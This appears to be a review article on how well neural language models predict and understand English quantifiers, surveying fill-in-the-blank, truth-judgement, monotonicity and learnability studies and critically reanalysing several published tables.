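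Nobody appears to have published a test of a pretrained language model (one already trained on a large body of text) on the quantifier dataset. Pezzelle, Sorodoc and colleagues link the data and code on their project page, but the 2019 follow-up listed there uses pictures and sound. The closest later tests use different sentences. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) had BERT fill in quantifiers in short generated statements about the properties of things, and *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) included only 58 sentences with a missing quantifier.

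A rerun would take few resources, and it could show whether a model that already represents how English sentences fit together predicts quantifiers better when given the neighbouring sentences, as people seemed to. But a current model may have been trained on many of the original sentences with the quantifier in place, so a fair rerun would also need new text.

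## Whether predicting a quantifier shows knowledge of its meaning

A model that restored every missing quantifier would clearly know a lot about how writers use these phrases. It might still not know what they mean. One argument for caution runs as follows:

1. Quantifiers leave traces in the words around them, such as "ever" after "none of" or a percentage after "more than half of".
2. A network trained on text can use these traces to restore a missing quantifier.
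3. Using the traces does not require knowing the quantifier's truth conditions.
4. A network that predicts quantifiers well has therefore shown only partial knowledge of their meaning.

Pezzelle and colleagues give evidence for the first two steps but don't state the last two. They conclude that people are better at "genuinely understanding the meaning of the (global) context", which is a claim about the passage rather than the quantifier. Someone can know what "most" means and still be unable to work out from a paragraph whether most of an island's birds are endemic. The researchers never asked anyone whether a quantified sentence was true, and their networks could not have been tested this way because they could only score nine phrases.

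A program can use a cue in the text to predict a quantifier without any information about the quantifier's truth conditions. For example, a program whose only rule is "answer 'most of' when the next words are 'the time'" would get some items right, but it could not determine whether 12 out of 20 is most. Other cues may still be related to meaning.

### Cues that carry some meaning

Pezzelle and colleagues counted polarity items, such as "ever" and "any", as a cue separate from meaning, but where these words can appear depends partly on what the quantifier means. The relevant property is the direction of inference a quantifier allows, which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) illustrate with cyclists in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. If few Amsterdammers ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. Linguists call "few" downward monotone because it allows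 this inference from a wider case to a narrower one. "Many" is upward monotone because it allows the reverse, so if many ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work.

Of the nine phrases in the 2018 test, "none of" and "few of" are downward monotone and the other seven are upward monotone. Polarity items such as "ever" are generally acceptable only in downward monotone settings. A network that answers "none of" or "few of" when the sentence contains "ever" is therefore tracking a difference in which inferences the phrases allow, even if it cannot make those inferences itself.

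The model might also just have memorised that "none" and "ever" tend to occur together. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), including Szymanik and Steinert-Threlkeld, tested this possibility in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next word in over 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, then trained a simple classifier to tell, from a network's internal state, whether the sentence so far had created a downward or upward monotone setting. The classifier was right 97% of the time. The team then removed every sentence containing a polarity item from the training text and trained new networks. Accuracy was still 95%, so the networks could learn the distinction without seeing a polarity item.

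In another experiment, the team removed only the training sentences in which a word like "no" came before a polarity item. The original networks had given the polarity item a higher probability after "no" than after "some" in 93% of cases, and networks trained without those sentences did so in 89%. For "every" against "some", as in "every senator who had ever", the figure fell from 79% to 69%. Memorised word pairs therefore explain only part of the networks' success.

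These results weaken the case for treating polarity items as a purely lexical cue, but Jumelet and colleagues leave open whether the networks had learned what follows from such sentences or had found some other property the sentences share. The 2018 networks had far less text to learn from, so they may have relied more on memorised pairs.

### Wrong guesses that show little

Someone can also guess wrong while knowing what the quantifiers mean. Pezzelle and colleagues told participants to choose the best option when more than one sounded correct, so an error can be a different preference among acceptable answers. People disagree about quantifiers even when they aren't guessing a missing word. In a dataset used for *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, three native English speakers chose quantifiers to say how many members of a category have a given property. When asked how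 many balloons are round, one chose "most", one "some" and one "no", though all three presumably knew what the words meant.

Pretrained language models also make mistakes that fit the quantifiers' meanings. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, collected 2,873 real sentences that began with "all", "most", "some" or no quantifier, along with their surrounding text. Some were Reddit comments from 2024, added because the models had not trained on them. For each sentence, the researchers tried all four options and picked the one that made the stated property easiest for a Mistral model to predict.

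For each kind of sentence, the model picked the original quantifier most often. When it missed "some", it mostly picked "most" and rarely "all". This is a reasonable mistake, because "most" and "some" are often true together, while a writer who chooses "some" usually has exceptions in mind, which would rule out "all". The task was easier than the 2018 one because it had four options instead of nine, but the results suggest that pretrained models can recover quantifiers from real passages.

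### Asking for truth instead of the missing word

A more direct test is to describe a situation and ask whether a quantified sentence about it is true. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *GQG*, generated 18,360 prompts of this kind. In one, 49 of 50 apples are large and the other is small, and the question is whether less than half of the apples are large. The prompts cover 15 quantifiers with exact definitions, including "all", "none" and "more than half".

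Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld tried the prompts on five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The models got between 46% and 52% right. The correct answer was "false" for 53.2% of the prompts, so always answering "false" would have beaten every model.

Those scores mostly reflect the models' tendency to repeat one answer. The published table also gives precision, which is the share of a model's "true" answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of true statements that it identified. The labels on these two columns seem to be swapped, because the accuracy figures add up only if they are switched back. If so, the largest model answered "true" to about 96% of the prompts, while the 1-billion-parameter model did so for about 23%. When a model gives nearly the same answer to every prompt, its score reveals little about how well it understands quantifiers.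 Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledge that a model's ability to follow instructions could affect its score, and they left instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, to later work. The scores come from small models of 2023 and don't show how well current models would do.

Their smaller experiment with another model, Mistral-7B, is more informative about meaning. The model's accuracy on "at least half" fell as the nouns went from common ones like "books" to rare ones like "lidars", although every score was only a little above 50%. Quantifiers are topic-neutral, so a model that had fully learned "at least half" would do equally well with any noun.

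"Many" and "few" have no fixed cut-off, so true-or-false questions with a single right answer don't work for them. In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead measured where people and models put the cut-off. A typical question stated that 234 of 500 balls were yellow and asked, "Are many balls yellow?" They varied the numbers to find the share at which most answers changed from no to yes. They did the same for "few", "more than half" and "less than half", testing 362 people and 15 language models.

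They expected models trained on text to do better with vague quantifiers, since those depend on usage, and worse with exact ones. They report the opposite: the models' cut-offs were closer to people's for "more than half" and "less than half" than for "many" and "few". Their own table of averages supports this only in part. It gives the average gap between the models' cut-offs and people's, shown here in percentage points:

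| Model group | Many | More than half | Few | Less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 21.0 | 31.3 | 16.3 | 34.1 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 16.1 | 30.9 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT models | 15.7 | 6.7 | 27.7 | 16.8 |

Only the three GPT models fit the headline finding. The base models, which have no training in following instructions, and the instruction-tuned models were both further from people on the exact quantifiers than on the vague ones. Mislabelled columns can't be the whole explanation, because swapping "many" with "more than half" and "few" with "less than half" would make the base and instruction-tuned results fit the finding but make the GPT results contradict it. Zhang and colleagues also present a chart in which only small base models depart from the reported pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction-tuned averages. Until someone resolves the conflict,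 the safest reading is that the finding holds for the GPT models and is uncertain for the other twelve.

Another result doesn't depend on those averages. People's cut-off for "many" stayed at about the same percentage whether there were 10 balls or 1,000, but the models' cut-offs for vague quantifiers tended to fall as the total rose. The models may have been responding partly to the raw count, treating 300 balls as many whatever the total. This isn't necessarily a mistake about meaning, because the wording was "many balls" rather than "many of the balls", and "many balls" can simply mean a large number of them.

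### The dispute over "few"

"Few" has caused the most disagreement. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 language models on 960 sentences from earlier experiments on human brain responses. The sentences came in sets such as these:

- Most squirrels gather nuts.
- Most squirrels gather nails.
- Few squirrels gather nuts.
- Few squirrels gather nails.

They counted a model as correct if it gave "nuts" the higher probability after "most" and "nails" the higher probability after "few". The models did well after "most" and badly after "few". Larger models were generally better after "most" and worse after "few". In the main experiment, no model gave the right answer after both quantifiers in more than about 5% of cases.

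A model might reasonably predict "nuts" if it expected the sentence to continue, as in "few squirrels gather nuts in summer". Michaelov and Bergen therefore ran the test again with a full stop after the last word. The results were similar, although the largest models improved slightly.

People's immediate reactions show some of the same insensitivity. In the original brain experiments, readers' responses indicated that they expected "crops" more than "worms" after "few farmers grow", even though they later judged the sentence with "crops" less plausible. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that as models get larger, their predictions increasingly resemble these quick reactions rather than people's considered judgements.

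Michaelov and Bergen cite the 2018 study as evidence that language models struggle to predict which quantifier a text uses, but they omit that its networks outscored people on single sentences.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, argued that the method was at fault and reanalysed the same model outputs. When Gupta removed the quantifiers and compared "squirrels gather nuts" with "squirrels gather nails", the curves looked almost the same as before. The test had mainly measured how strongly a model associates squirrels with nuts, an association that grows with model size. The sentence treated as correct, "few squirrels gather nails", was also strange because it suggests that some do.

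Gupta instead kept the final word fixed and changed the quantifier. "Mail" should be more likely after "most postmen carry" than after "few postmen carry", and "oil" should be less likely after "most" than after "few". Larger models did better on this measure, but even the best one, the largest GPT-3, scored only about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

This is a fairer test because the association between postmen and mail is the same on both sides of the comparison. Its results undermine the claim that models get worse at interpreting "few" as they get larger, but support the broader finding that quantifiers only weakly affected these models' predictions.

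Gupta also compared sentences with and without a quantifier and concluded that larger models understand "most" less well. This conclusion is weaker because it relies on the assumption that "most" should make "mail" more likely than it is after plain "postmen carry". A statement without a quantifier often already expresses a strong generalisation. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues looked for the quantifier that best fitted such sentences, and "all" and "most" were each the best fit about 40% of the time. If "postmen carry" already implies "most", adding the word need not change the prediction.

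### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with pictures help separate a quantifier's truth conditions from its typical use. Montero and colleagues showed pictures of shapes to people and to five image-and-text models, and asked both to choose a quantifier for the squares and estimate what share of the shapes were squares. From the two answers, the researchers could tell whether a model had misjudged the picture or was using the quantifier differently from people.

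People most often used "most" for shares of 91–100%. Two models trained to reason at length before answering, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, most often used it for shares between 51% and 70%. "Most" is true of those shares, so the models' typical use fit the definition but differed from people's. People may have chosen "most" for nearly full pictures partly because "all" was not an option, but the models had the same four choices.

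GPT-4o, which had no such reasoning training, sometimes broke the definition. When it used "most", the middle half of its own estimates of the share ranged from 40% to 70%, so misjudging the picture can't explain the uses below 50%.

The fill-in-the-blank test depends heavily on how writers typically use quantifiers. A model could know that "most" means more than half and still lose marks by using it where English writers would prefer another phrase. The human ratings in *VAQUUM* (2025) are suited to studying this. They measure how acceptable various quantified statements are for a given picture, so several quantifiers can be acceptable at once. The paper also compares these ratings with the judgements of image-and-text models.

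Other recent work suggests that language models can state truth conditions in words. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tested models on sentences such as "the cows are in the barn" when one cow is outside. Under the theories of meaning it draws on, this sentence is true only if all the cows are in the barn, and neither true nor false if only some of them are. The models tended to call it false, and 92% of their written explanations for that answer restated the sentence as a claim about all the cows. This is the right condition for truth, but the models treated anything short of it as false. A written explanation doesn't always reveal how a model reached its answer, but these models could clearly state the truth condition, which the 2018 test did not require.

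Models have more difficulty when quantifiers are combined. *Q-COMP* contains 14,160 items built from descriptions that nest one quantifier inside another, up to four levels deep. A two-level example is "a box that touches all of the circles that touch none of the squares". The models' performance fell sharply with each added level, and they had particular trouble with the French words for "all", "none" and "several". Sentences with two quantifiers can also be ambiguous. For example, "every child climbed a tree" might involve one tree or several. In *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong compared how models and people interpret such sentences in English and Chinese, and found that most models preferred the reading that follows the order of the words.

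### Learning a meaning from situations

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik have since trained networks directly to judge whether expressions are true. *Cognitive Thermometers* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik 2026) reviews experiments in which a network receives a description of a situation and a label that works like an invented word. The experimenters decide what the label means, and the network learns to predict whether it is true of each situation. In one experiment, the label meant "at least 4" for some networks and "at least 6 or at most 2" for others. The networks could learn both meanings, but they learned "at least 4" faster.

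"At least 4" is upward monotone, while "at least 6 or at most 2" is neither upward nor downward monotone. Linguists have proposed that simple quantifier words in every language are monotone or combine monotone meanings, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik think this may be because such meanings are easier to learn. In later experiments with a much wider range of invented quantifiers, the more monotone ones were generally easier to learn. The order of difficulty was similar for LSTMs and for transformers, which most current language models use.

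A rival explanation is that monotone meanings have shorter formulas in logical notation. But the length of a formula depends on the symbols available. Each of the same 65,536 yes-or-no categories can be written with at most eight symbols in a notation with nine logical operators, but takes up to thirty-five in one with only "or" and "not". In a reanalysis of the learning data, ease of learning predicted monotonicity much better than formula length did. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that no order of difficulty can hold for every possible learner and every possible set of meanings, but they conjecture that theirs holds for general-purpose learners and the kinds of meaning that human languages use.

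The 2018 networks had to predict a missing quantifier from the surrounding text, with no situation to check it against. The later networks are given a quantifier and a situation, without surrounding text, and have to predict the truth value. Their success shows that networks can learn truth conditions from examples labeled true or false, but not how much of that knowledge a network can get from ordinary writing, which rarely has such labels.
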